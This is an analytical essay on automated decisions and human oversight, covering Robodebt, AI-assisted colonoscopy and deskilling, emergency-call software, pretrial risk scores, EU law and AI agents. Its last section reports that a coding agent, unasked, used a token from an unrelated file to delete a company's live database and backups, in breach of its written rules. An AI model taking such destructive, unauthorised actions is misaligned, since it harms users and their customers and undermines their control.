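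Robodebt did not save the government money. Money magazine puts the cost to government agencies at A$971 million. The two settlements bring the total to about A$1.6 billion, close to what the whole package was meant to save. The comparison is rough because the debts based on payslips did bring in some money. The online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in many temporary workers to deal with enquiries, which was an unplanned cost.

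### Bad law or bad automation?

Robodebt's failure may seem to have little to do with automation. A clerk could have produced the same false debts by hand, and in 2015 staff were already using tax data to raise debts against people who did not reply. People chose the rule that the software applied, and people left income averaging out of the Cabinet proposal and misled the Ombudsman.

Before Robodebt, officers averaged incomes only in limited circumstances, often after the recipient had agreed that the average matched their real earnings, and this caused no comparable disaster. Robodebt applied the same calculation automatically to anyone who failed to provide an acceptable explanation, so a method that was sometimes reasonable became a source of common-mode error.

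The averaging rule made the debts unsound, but there were so many of them largely because the system was automated. At 20,000 files a year, officers would have reviewed about 87,000 files while Robodebt ran. Even if they had got every one wrong, they would have harmed only a fifth as many people as Robodebt did. The department could have hired more officers, but the expected savings depended on not needing them. The department's earlier data matching suggests that the harm would have been far smaller if software had only found mismatches and left the rest to officers.

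The Dutch childcare-benefit affair is a better example of harm from a bad rule. The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters. Software scored applications for risk, but officials examined those with high scores and made the decisions. Parents still had to repay entire benefits over small mistakes, because the authority interpreted the law as all or nothing. Automation mainly affected who came under suspicion, since the software treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Shorten (2021), an Australian opposition politician at the time, pointed out that the Dutch government had resigned over the affair while no Australian minister had lost a post over Robodebt.

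The Royal Commission recommended that departments explain automated decisions in plain language, give people a clear way to challenge them, and publish the rules behind them. Publishing the rules would probably have exposed Robodebt's main error early, because anyone who knew benefits law could have worked through an example like the one above. *No more Robodebt* (Wright, 2026) reports that a private member's bill in September 2026 would make transparency, review rights and human oversight compulsory. Oversight would have helped only if officers had been free to use their judgment. The Centrelink worker who spoke out in January 2017 said staff were not allowed to check the automated results against evidence people had already provided.

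## AI in colonoscopy and the loss of doctors' skill

AI for colonoscopy leaves the final decision to a doctor, whereas Robodebt gave officers almost no say in its decisions. The AI's value therefore depends on whether doctors pay attention to it and whether they can still perform colonoscopies well without it.

During a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a flexible tube with a camera through the large bowel and looks for polyps, which are growths on its lining. Some polyps are adenomas, which can slowly turn into cancer, so the doctor removes them. The standard measure of how well a doctor searches is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to die of bowel cancer afterwards. The measure is crude because finding one adenoma out of four counts as much as finding all four.

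The AI analyses the live video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. The doctor then looks more closely and decides whether to remove it. The AI only gives advice and has no direct control, but doctors can still delegate much of the searching to it. Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Meets Expertise*, interviewed 13 Canadian doctors who had used such software. Early-career doctors often responded to every alert. Mid-career doctors mostly searched for themselves and used the AI to catch anything they missed, while most late-career doctors stopped using it because the false alarms distracted them. Some studies have counted 26 or 27 false alarms per examination, most of them very brief.

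### More adenomas, but mostly small ones

In trials, AI helps doctors find more adenomas. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* cites a meta-analysis of more than 30,000 people in which AI raised the share of patients found to have an adenoma from 36.7 to 44.7 per cent and reduced the share of adenomas that doctors missed from 35.3 to 16.1 per cent. But the share of patients found to have an advanced growth, the kind most likely to be or become cancer, rose only from 11.5 to 12.7 per cent. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, a randomised trial at centres that already found many adenomas, reports that the additional adenomas found with AI were mainly tiny.

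Experienced doctors may benefit less from AI. In *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting*, a trial with 497 patients in Europe and Canada, experienced doctors found adenomas in 38.4 per cent of examinations with AI and 37.7 per cent without. A randomised study in German private practices also found that AI gave experienced doctors no measurable advantage, according to heise online's *Colonoscopy study*.

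A much larger study in American veterans' hospitals was more favourable. In *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026) compared 42 randomly chosen facilities that received AI with 97 that did not. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7 to 54.9 per cent at the facilities with AI and fell from 51.8 to 51.1 per cent at the others. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports that Dominitz had expected AI to help weaker doctors most, but doctors with high detection rates improved about as much. The facilities with AI did not find significantly more cancers, and the researchers had no data on polyp size.

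Nobody yet knows how much AI reduces deaths from bowel cancer. *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (GI & Hepatology News, 2026) describes seemingly encouraging results from an analysis of American health records. Among patients examined between 2015 and 2019, 0.21 per cent were diagnosed with cancer 6 to 36 months later, compared with 0.11 per cent of those examined between 2022 and 2025. But the study compared two periods rather than examinations with and without AI, and its lead researcher warns that it does not show causation. Patients examined in 2025 had also been followed for less than 36 months when the results came out in May 2026. The records seem incomplete too, because they show adenomas in only 1.8 per cent of patients in the first period and 3.6 per cent in the second, while doctors in trials find them in more than a third of patients.

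Finding more small polyps also has drawbacks. A simulation described in HospiMedica's *AI assisted colonoscopy detects more polyps but has modest effect* predicted 20 per cent more follow-up colonoscopies over ten years, with little effect on cancer risk. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* cites a 39 per cent increase in removals of hyperplastic polyps, which are usually harmless. Expert bodies have weighed these drawbacks differently. The European endoscopy society ESGE weakly recommends AI. The Hospitalist (2025) reports that an American panel made no recommendation, while the medical journal BMJ's panel, which had collaborated on the same evidence review, recommended against using AI.

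### Four Polish centres before and after AI

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), a study from Poland, was the first to suggest that using AI makes doctors worse at working without it. It covered four centres that introduced AI in late 2021 and from then on used it only on randomly scheduled days. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the change to give doctors time to get used to the AI. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

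Before their centres introduced AI, these doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4 per cent. Afterwards they found them in 145 of 648 examinations without AI, or 22.4 per cent, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Detection fell at all four centres and for most of the doctors. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, from 0.062 to 0.063, so any additional adenomas that doctors missed were probably less dangerous.

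Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less while using AI. Bainbridge's prediction that unused skills fade fits these doctors less well, because they still worked without AI in 47 per cent of their examinations. A doctor with decades of experience is unlikely to forget within three months what an adenoma looks like, but could well get into the habit of waiting for the AI to mark one with a box on the screen.

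The drop may have had other causes, since the researchers could not randomly assign patients to the period before or after AI. The number of examinations that qualified for the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. It rose mainly because Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres see more patients from their waiting lists. The increase could have made doctors rush, but their total workload may have risen much less, because they no longer had screening patients to examine.

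It also changed which patients came. The later patients were slightly younger (median age 59 instead of 62), which tends to lower detection, but more of them were men (45 per cent instead of 38), which tends to raise it. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. However, the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients, so the two groups may have differed in ways that the researchers could not adjust for.

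In the examinations they carried out with AI during the same months, the same doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent, also below the 28.4 per cent before AI. An earlier trial had found that this product raised detection by about a fifth. If the doctors had become worse only at working without AI, they should have reached about 34 per cent with it (28.4 × 1.2). If instead the later patients had fewer adenomas, and doctors without AI would have found them in 22.4 per cent of examinations anyway, AI should have raised this to about 27 per cent. The actual figure is much closer to 27 per cent, so a change in patients explains the results at least as well as a loss of skill.

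Budzyń and colleagues interpret the same figures differently. They suspect that many trials exaggerated the benefit of AI because the doctors had already become worse at the unassisted examinations used for comparison. This may be true of some trials, but it can't explain the gain in the veterans' hospitals, where the comparison facilities had not received the devices.

The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7 per cent, also had the largest drop, 12.1 percentage points. Chance may account for part of that drop, because an unusually high rate over three months is often followed by a more ordinary one. Chance is a weaker explanation for the average drop across all four centres.

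### Contrary results from Norway and Japan

A Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, whether or not it was an adenoma. Mori had also worked on the Polish study.

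| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with up to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, only the less experienced doctors' improvement while using AI was statistically significant. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error after AI includes a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent, so the study does not rule out a moderate loss of skill.

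The two studies also tested different conditions. The Polish doctors alternated between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using AI. Or the experienced Norwegians may have lost little skill because they had never relied much on the AI, which would also explain why the AI didn't help them.

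Kudo, Ide and colleagues studied a Japanese hospital that had AI in half of its endoscopy units for three years (*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*). Detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who had started with high detection rates continued to improve. But three years of practice can itself make doctors better, which could hide a small loss of skill from using AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss only in the Polish study.

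Doctors had considered the risk before anyone measured it. European guidelines warned about it in 2019, and a quarter of the 124 doctors surveyed in the veterans' study worried about relying on AI too much. Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that they had expected a small effect at most. The veterans' health service has since decided to buy AI for all its facilities, although Dominitz compares the technology to blind-spot indicators in cars, which may make drivers more likely to have an accident when they drive without them.

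AI may also keep trainees from ever learning to search properly on their own. According to the limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, an editorial on the veterans' study warned that AI could hide a trainee's lack of skill until the trainee has to work without it. The Norwegian results are mildly reassuring, but even the less experienced doctors in that study had done at least 100 colonoscopies before it began, and three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations after the AI was removed.

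### How often AI would have to be unavailable

Suppose that the Polish doctors really did lose skill because of AI. Doctors could still find more adenomas overall if they rarely had to work without it. Let g be the number of percentage points that AI adds to a doctor's original detection rate, l the number of points the doctor loses when working without it, and u the share of examinations in which AI is unavailable. The average change in detection is

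(1 − u)g − ul

which is positive as long as

u < g/(g + l)

With the 8.0-point gain from the meta-analysis and the 6.0-point loss from Poland, the loss would cancel the benefit if AI were unavailable in 8/14, or 57 per cent, of examinations. The table shows this threshold for other gains and for both ends of the Polish confidence interval. The gain for the veterans' hospitals combines the rise at facilities with AI and the slight fall at the others.

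| Source of the gain from AI | Loss of 1.6 points | Loss of 6.0 points | Loss of 10.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-analysis (8.0 points) | 83% | 57% | 43% |
| Veterans' hospitals (4.9 points) | 75% | 45% | 32% |
| Trial with experienced doctors (0.7 points) | 30% | 10% | 6% |

If the equipment fails on five of 250 working days a year, AI is unavailable 2 per cent of the time, which is below every threshold in the table. For a doctor who also works two days a week at a clinic without AI, the share of time without it is above several of the thresholds. An autopilot may hand over control in an emergency, but the AI is no more likely to break down when a patient has a dangerous growth, so the stakes in an examination without it are about the same as in any other.

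The calculation assumes that gains and losses measured in different countries apply to the same doctors, and that every examination with an adenoma is equally important. It also treats the loss as fixed, although doctors who work without AI only a few days a year get less practice than the Polish doctors did and might lose more than 6 points. If Budzyń and colleagues are right about the trials, the calculation also overstates the gain. For example, if 6 of the 8 points in the meta-analysis reflected skill the doctors had already lost when they worked without AI, the true gain would be 2 points, and the threshold would fall from 57 to 25 per cent.

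The Polish figures taken alone are much less favourable. Doctors found adenomas in 24.0 per cent of all the later examinations, with and without AI combined, which was 4.4 points less than before. Their rate was lower even when they used AI, so having AI available all the time would not have restored the original rate. This would be a strong argument against AI if the patients had been comparable.

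### Cardiac arrests in Danish emergency calls

AI can also fail to help because people don't act on its advice. *What do we loose when machines take the decisions?* (Bolander, 2019) discusses Danish software that monitors emergency calls and shows the dispatcher a warning when it detects a possible cardiac arrest. Bolander presents it as a case where adding AI seemed to involve no loss.

Bolander, a professor of logic and AI, argues that machines solve problems differently from people, so replacing a person can mean losing abilities that nobody thought to test. People can use context and general knowledge to handle unfamiliar things. An image-recognition system may lack both; Instagram's system, for example, blocked a picture of an Easter cake as nudity. People can also give reasons for their decisions and discuss them. Bolander thinks that for people to trust AI as much as they trust each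 other, AI probably has to be able to explain its own decisions, rather than have outsiders explain them with special tools. He therefore proposes using AI only where the work is at least as good as before in every respect and where AI makes decisions more transparent, fair and explainable.

This rule is demanding, but dispatchers who recognise a cardiac arrest from a caller's voice and breathing can't fully explain how they do it either. Bolander therefore saw no loss of explainability. He thought the only immediate threat was that dispatchers might develop "blind faith" in the software and stop listening for themselves. He relied on a study of past calls in which the software recognised more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers. The study did not test whether dispatchers would do better with the software's help.

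Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested this in a randomised trial in Copenhagen. When the software detected a possible cardiac arrest, it warned the dispatcher in a random half of the calls. The main analysis covered 654 confirmed cardiac arrests. Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 with the warning (93.1 per cent) and 304 of 336 without it (90.5 per cent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Recognition took about 1.7 minutes in both groups.

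The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit, and the dispatchers had little room to improve because they already recognised nine in ten of these cases. But the software flagged all 318 cases in the first group, on average 20 seconds before the dispatchers recognised them. The dispatchers would have caught the 22 cases they missed if they had acted on every warning.

The dispatchers had some reason not to act on the warnings, since more than four in five were false alarms. Blomberg and colleagues estimate that acting on all of them would have identified 54 more cardiac arrests during the study but would have meant sending 1,519 more ambulances, or about 28 for each additional case. That might well be worthwhile for a condition that kills within minutes, since it would have increased the number of ambulances sent by only 2.7 per cent. But a dispatcher who has just seen several false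 alarms may not think it worthwhile.

The software also failed to process a quarter of all calls because its server was too small, so AI can be unavailable far more often than a few days a year. If colonoscopy AI failed as often, a 6-point loss of skill would outweigh the small gain in the trial with experienced doctors, but not the gain in the veterans' hospitals.

Bolander's worry about blind faith remains untested. The trial compared only calls that the software had identified as possible cardiac arrests, so it could not show whether dispatchers listened less carefully when no warning appeared.

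## Risk scores in court and the rule that a human must decide

Like the Danish dispatchers, judges who receive a risk score can ignore it. Many laws treat this freedom as a safeguard, on the assumption that a person will correct the machine's errors. Researchers have tested that assumption in American courts, including in two randomised trials.

### What a pretrial risk score predicts

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home until the trial. The judge can accept a promise to return to court or demand cash bail, a sum the defendant must deposit before release. Defendants who can't pay usually stay in jail, although no court has found them guilty.

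Dozens of jurisdictions give their judges advisory risk scores from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, explain that it uses the defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history. It rates the risks of a missed court date and a new offence, each from 1 to 6, and flags a raised risk of violence. Race and gender are not inputs, though a criminal record can reflect unequal policing. The scores are calculated the same way everywhere, but each jurisdiction has its own rules for turning them into a recommendation.

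The risk score also predicts only what will happen if the judge does not demand bail. Suppose two defendants each have a 30 per cent risk of a new arrest without bail. Bail would lower the risk to 10 per cent for one and make no difference for the other. Both get the same score, but bail is useful only for the first. Bail could even raise the risk for someone who gets into financial trouble to pay it. Imai and colleagues therefore propose "triage scores", which would compare the likely results of each decision the judge could make, but they have not built one for courts.

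### Predicted gains, and what happened in Kentucky and Virginia

In 2018 the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and his colleagues used records from New York City to simulate what would happen if courts followed an algorithm's recommendations about which defendants to release. They estimated that courts could jail up to 42 per cent fewer people with no increase in crime, or reduce crime by up to 25 per cent with no increase in jailing.

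Kentucky made risk scores a mandatory part of bail decisions in 2011. Megan Stevenson, a legal scholar and economist, studied more than a million criminal cases there. Judges changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly, and the changes faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also rose. Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities in detention after accounting for different trends between regions. In a brief on Kentucky and Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) concluded that the effects of risk scores "depend crucially on how judges use them".

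Virginia used scores for sentencing rather than bail. According to a Harvard data science initiative that hosted a talk by Stevenson (HDSI, 2021), judges were explicitly told that the scores were meant to lower the prison population. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found no detectable fall in incarceration and no gain in public safety. Judges did give longer sentences to defendants with high scores and shorter ones to those with low scores, though an earlier version of the paper reports that they seemed to use the scores less over time.

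Judges were also consistently more lenient with young defendants than the recommendations were. Young people reoffend more often, so youth raises the score and counts toward a harsher sentence, while judges have traditionally regarded it as a reason for mercy. In Stevenson and Doleac's simulations, following the recommendations strictly would have put fewer people in prison but lengthened young people's sentences. The judges' discretion therefore preserved leniency for young defendants, but it also prevented the reduction in imprisonment that the scores were supposed to bring in Virginia.

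### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Kentucky and Virginia introduced their scores for everyone, so other changes at the time may have affected the results. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge saw the PSA only if the case number ended in an even digit, which made the assignment practically random. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) analysed the first 1,891 cases, with a year of follow-up.

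| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Judge did not demand cash bail | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Defendant missed a court date | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| New criminal activity | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| New violent criminal activity | 5.2% | 6.3% |

Chance could easily explain each of these differences. The score may have made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men it rated as risky. Women avoided cash bail in 83.8 per cent of cases with the score and 79.1 per cent without it. The evidence is only suggestive, because few of the defendants were women. The score made little difference to the gap between white and non-white defendants.

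Even with similar totals, the judge's decisions could have been better if the judge released different people. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, tested this with a slightly updated version of the data. They looked at two kinds of error. A false release is a decision not to demand bail from someone who then offends. Unnecessary bail is bail demanded from someone who would not have offended without it. Nobody can count unnecessary bail directly, because nobody knows what those defendants would have done if the judge had not demanded bail.

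Random assignment gets around this problem. Let S be the share of defendants who would not offend if released without bail. The judge either releases these people, which is a correct release, or demands unnecessary bail from them. If F is the share of false releases and C the share of correct ones, the error rate is

E = F + (S − C)

S is unknown, but it should be about the same with and without the score, because chance determined which cases came with one. It therefore cancels out of the comparison:

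E₁ − E₀ = (F₁ − C₁) − (F₀ − C₀)

In the first 1,891 cases, false releases fell from 22.4 per cent without the score to 21.3 per cent with it, and correct releases rose from 52.4 to 53.1 per cent. The error rate therefore fell by just under 2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about plus or minus 7 points. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no significant improvement. A modest benefit or harm would be hard to detect in a trial of this size.

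They also found that the score alone would have done worse than the judge, mainly because it would have led to more unnecessary bail. The judge departed from the recommendations in slightly more than 30 per cent of cases, usually to be more lenient. In this court, keeping a person in charge prevented errors that full delegation would have caused. But the result may depend as much on the judge as on the score. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) points out that the 2020 analysis covers only one judge.

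### Harsher judges in Utah

A larger trial in four Utah counties produced a different result. It covered 9,855 first arrests and again randomized whether the judge saw the PSA. Judges decided without a hearing, using a file that contained the charges, a police officer's short account of the arrest and any criminal history they chose to look up. The table is based on Imai and colleagues' figures for new arrests or citations within two years.

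| Per 100 defendants | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| No cash bail, no new arrest | 16.1 | 20.6 |
| No cash bail, new arrest | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| Cash bail | 81.7 | 76.4 |

The score lowered the error rate by just under 4 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 2, by the same calculation as for Wisconsin. Judges who had the score made about 4.5 more correct releases per 100 defendants and 0.8 more false ones. This is a clear improvement if both kinds of error are equally bad, and it is worse only if one false release does more harm than about five cases of unnecessary bail.

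Imai and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a more detailed model. The more harm they assume cash bail does, the stronger the case for showing judges the score, though for some assumed levels of harm the data don't show whether the score helps. Their model can also account for whether bail prevents anything, which the simple error rate leaves out. Almost a quarter of the defendants who had to post bail, and who were also too risky to release without it according to the score, were arrested again anyway.

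The PSA had more room to improve decisions in Utah because the judges there were much harsher than its recommendations. Judges who had not seen the score demanded bail from four in five of the defendants for whom it recommended release without bail. Judges who had seen it still did so for more than seven in ten. Following the recommendations would have meant much less bail in Utah but more in Wisconsin, where they were harsher than the judge. A county therefore can't simply rely on a trial from elsewhere to predict what the PSA would do in its own court.

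Arnold Ventures, the foundation that paid to develop the PSA, also helped fund both trials. The unfavourable results from Wisconsin suggest that its funding did not determine what the researchers reported.

### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still ask for a human to intervene and can contest the outcome. A separate directive sets a similar rule for the police and criminal courts.

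The word "solely" raises the question of how much a person has to contribute to a decision. The EU's Court of Justice addressed part of this question in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her credit score. The agency withheld the details and argued that it only supplied information, while the lender made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency could have avoided Article 22 by attributing the decision to the lender, and the lender could not have explained a score it had not calculated.

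The ruling makes a score's legal status depend on how people use it, which is difficult to observe. Agreement with a score is a poor measure of reliance on it. The judge in Wisconsin agreed with the PSA in almost 70 per cent of cases without seeing it, and seeing it raised agreement by only about 5.6 percentage points. An inspector who knew only how often the judge agreed with the score after seeing it might conclude that the judge mostly followed it. Measuring how strongly a bank relies on credit scores would likewise require knowing what its staff would have decided without them.

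The AI Act adds duties for the companies that build AI systems. Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article describes as the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output". These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring, so there is little experience so far of how Article 14 works in practice.

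Experiments have found that briefing people about automation bias does little to reduce it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes between people who never look at the contradictory evidence and people who see it but defer to the machine. A reminder to check might help the first group, but probably not the second, who have already seen the evidence.

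### Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, analysed 41 policy documents from around the world and thinks rules of this kind are mistaken. According to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), critics such as Green see little evidence that people can supervise algorithms reliably. People accept wrong outputs and override correct ones, and attempts to help them, such as training them or showing the system's confidence level, have had inconsistent results.

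Green's second objection is that the rules do harm by reassuring people. An agency can defend a flawed tool by saying that an official always makes the final decision. If something goes wrong, the official takes the blame, even though they did not choose the tool and cannot fix it. Green would require an agency, before it uses an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to show that people can oversee it.

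The court studies support his demand for evidence more than his pessimism about people. When the Wisconsin judge departed from the score, the judge was right often enough to do better than the score would have done alone. Sterz and colleagues also cite cases in which operators caught a machine's errors. But nobody could have predicted from the design of the PSA that it would make almost no difference in one state and lead to noticeably more releases in another.

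Such evidence takes a long time to collect. The trial in Wisconsin assigned cases for 30 months and was designed to follow defendants for two years. But a court can start using a score before the results are in. It can show the score in a random half of cases from the beginning, at little extra cost, and stop if the results are bad.

### When oversight can work

Sterz and colleagues start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. They argue that an overseer is effective only if four conditions hold:

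- The overseer has the power to change the system or its effects.
- The overseer knows enough about the situation, including what could go wrong and how to prevent it.
- The overseer has enough self-control to choose an action and carry it out, which requires being alert.
- The overseer intends to reduce the risk.

Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three together make a person morally responsible for the outcome. This offers one answer to Green's worry about blame, since an official who lacks the power or knowledge to prevent a mistake is not responsible for it, even if the procedure assigns them responsibility. The staff who were not allowed to correct Robodebt's results lacked the power. The pilots of Lion Air 610 had some power over MCAS but did not know it existed.

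Judges clearly have the power to depart from a risk score, but their knowledge is more limited. In Utah, they decided without ever meeting the defendant. No judge can learn whether someone in jail would have offended if released, so a judge who demands bail too often gets little feedback. The condition of good intentions is the hardest to apply. A judge who spares a 19-year-old from prison despite a high score is failing as an overseer if the only goal is to prevent crime, but not if the law also values mercy towards the young.

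Seeing a high risk score first can make a judge notice mainly the facts that fit it, so a court could show the score only after the judge has reached a provisional decision. Sterz and colleagues note that making people think for themselves first seems to reduce this effect, although those people like the system less. Holding overseers accountable may make them more attentive. But if they have to write a report every time they override the system, they may let a doubtful result stand to avoid the paperwork.

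The conditions are less useful for deciding whether a particular arrangement is good enough, because Sterz and colleagues accept that effectiveness is a matter of degree and do not say how much a given use requires.

### Requiring the tool to be better than people

A stricter rule, which would not rely on oversight, would let a tool take over a high-stakes decision only if the tool is clearly better at it than a competent person. The argument for this rule is that people stop checking automated systems carefully, and neither experience nor training reliably prevents this automation complacency. The most dangerous machine is therefore one that is good enough for people to trust but still makes serious mistakes. If a machine makes far fewer errors than people do, the lack of close checking matters little.

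The rule can apply to parts of a decision. A border agency could let a machine check passports if it does this almost perfectly, and have officers question travellers, so that they have a real job instead of watching a machine. The rule also has an exception for tools that are obviously imperfect but use information that people can't easily process themselves, such as patterns in thousands of old cases. People are less likely to defer to a tool they don't fully trust. Risk scores are a standard example, though people may become complacent again as the scores improve.

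The court results fit this account fairly well. In Wisconsin, the PSA was not better than the judge, so the rule would correctly have kept it from replacing the judge. Judges in both trials often disagreed with the PSA, so they were hardly complacent. But the rule needs its exception, because without it the rule would also have kept the score from judges in Utah, where it seems to have improved their decisions even though nobody had shown it was better than the judges.

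People must also agree on the goal before they can call one option "clearly better." Everyone would call a misread passport an error, but Virginia's score would have lowered imprisonment and treated young defendants more harshly, and people can reasonably disagree about whether that is better. More accurate predictions would not settle that disagreement.

Another way to limit the damage is to let software make only decisions that favour the person affected. In 2018, New Zealand's accident compensation agency designed software that can accept a simple claim but cannot reject one. Any claim it doesn't accept goes to a member of staff. A mistaken acceptance costs the agency money, but no injured person loses compensation because of the software alone. Robodebt's software, by contrast, could impose a debt without any officer's approval.

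A court could similarly use a score to release defendants automatically without bail, but never to jail them. In Utah, this rule would have released about two-thirds of defendants without bail, while judges who had no score released 18 per cent that way. The rule would also have ignored the judges' own assessments. Among defendants whom the rule would have released but whose judges had not seen the score, 9.8 per cent of those released without bail were arrested again, compared with 14.0 per cent of those who had to post bail. Bail itself may have affected the second figure, but the difference suggests that the judges noticed something in the files that the score missed.

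## AI agents that act on a user's computer

An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that carries out a task in many steps by editing files, running commands or using websites. A judge who receives a risk score still makes the decision, but someone who uses an agent hands over decisions and most of the work. Programmers were the first to use agents widely. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, software development accounts for nearly half of the actions that agents take through the programming interface of the AI company Anthropic, and no other field accounts for more than a few per cent.

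### Delegating the task and the method

A user who asks an agent to fix a broken login page doesn't specify which files it may change, whether it may delete anything, or when it should stop and ask. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) argues that users can't avoid leaving these things unspecified, because they describe tasks briefly and in ordinary language. The agent has to interpret the request, choose the steps and report what it did, so users delegate wide discretion along with the task. By contrast, engineers could list in advance what an insulin pump or MCAS might do, because the pump only sets doses and MCAS could only move the stabiliser.

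An agent's discretion over how to do a task makes it useful, since a user who had to spell out every step might as well do the work. It also makes the risk hard to estimate, because the possible harms depend on which files, passwords and accounts the agent can reach.

How much a user delegates depends on the agent's settings. An agent that has to ask before each command only gives advice, while one that runs commands without asking has direct control.

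### The deletion of PocketOS's database

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. According to the AI Incident Database, a coding agent deleted the company's main database on 24 April 2026. The agent was the programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6. About thirty hours after the deletion, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gave a detailed account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

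The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when it came across login details that didn't match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It did this with an access token, a kind of password for programs, that it found in a file unrelated to the task. The deletion took nine seconds and erased the live database that customers were using, along with the backups stored with it.

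The most recent copy that PocketOS could restore was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that Crane announced on 27 April that the data had been recovered. According to Railway's account in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the company keeps separate off-site copies in case of disasters, and the deletion had made the backups look unavailable to the customer. The lasting damage was much smaller than it first seemed, but the rental firms still lost a weekend.

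Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know that it could also delete data. Abdelwahab confirms that the token gave access to the whole account. Crane complains that Railway offered no way to restrict such tokens. Abdelwahab replies that narrower ones existed but that Railway had not made the choice obvious. Someone who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the same request from a program took effect immediately. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to requests from programs.

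The agent had written instructions to avoid destructive commands. When Crane asked for an explanation, it produced a text that listed the rules it had broken and attributed the deletion to a guess that only the staging environment would be affected. This text, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation for almost anything when asked. The rule it quoted referred to commands for git, a tool that tracks versions of code, and did not mention storage. Nothing enforced the rule, and Crane concludes that written instructions can't be the only safeguard.

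In the terms borrowed from research on natural disasters, the agent's error was the hazard, the token's wide access increased exposure, and keeping the backups with the data increased vulnerability. Both the exposure and the vulnerability existed before PocketOS used the agent, and a careless employee with the same token could have done the same damage. But few employees would search unrelated files for a password to fix a minor problem in a test system, and PocketOS had unknowingly relied on that.

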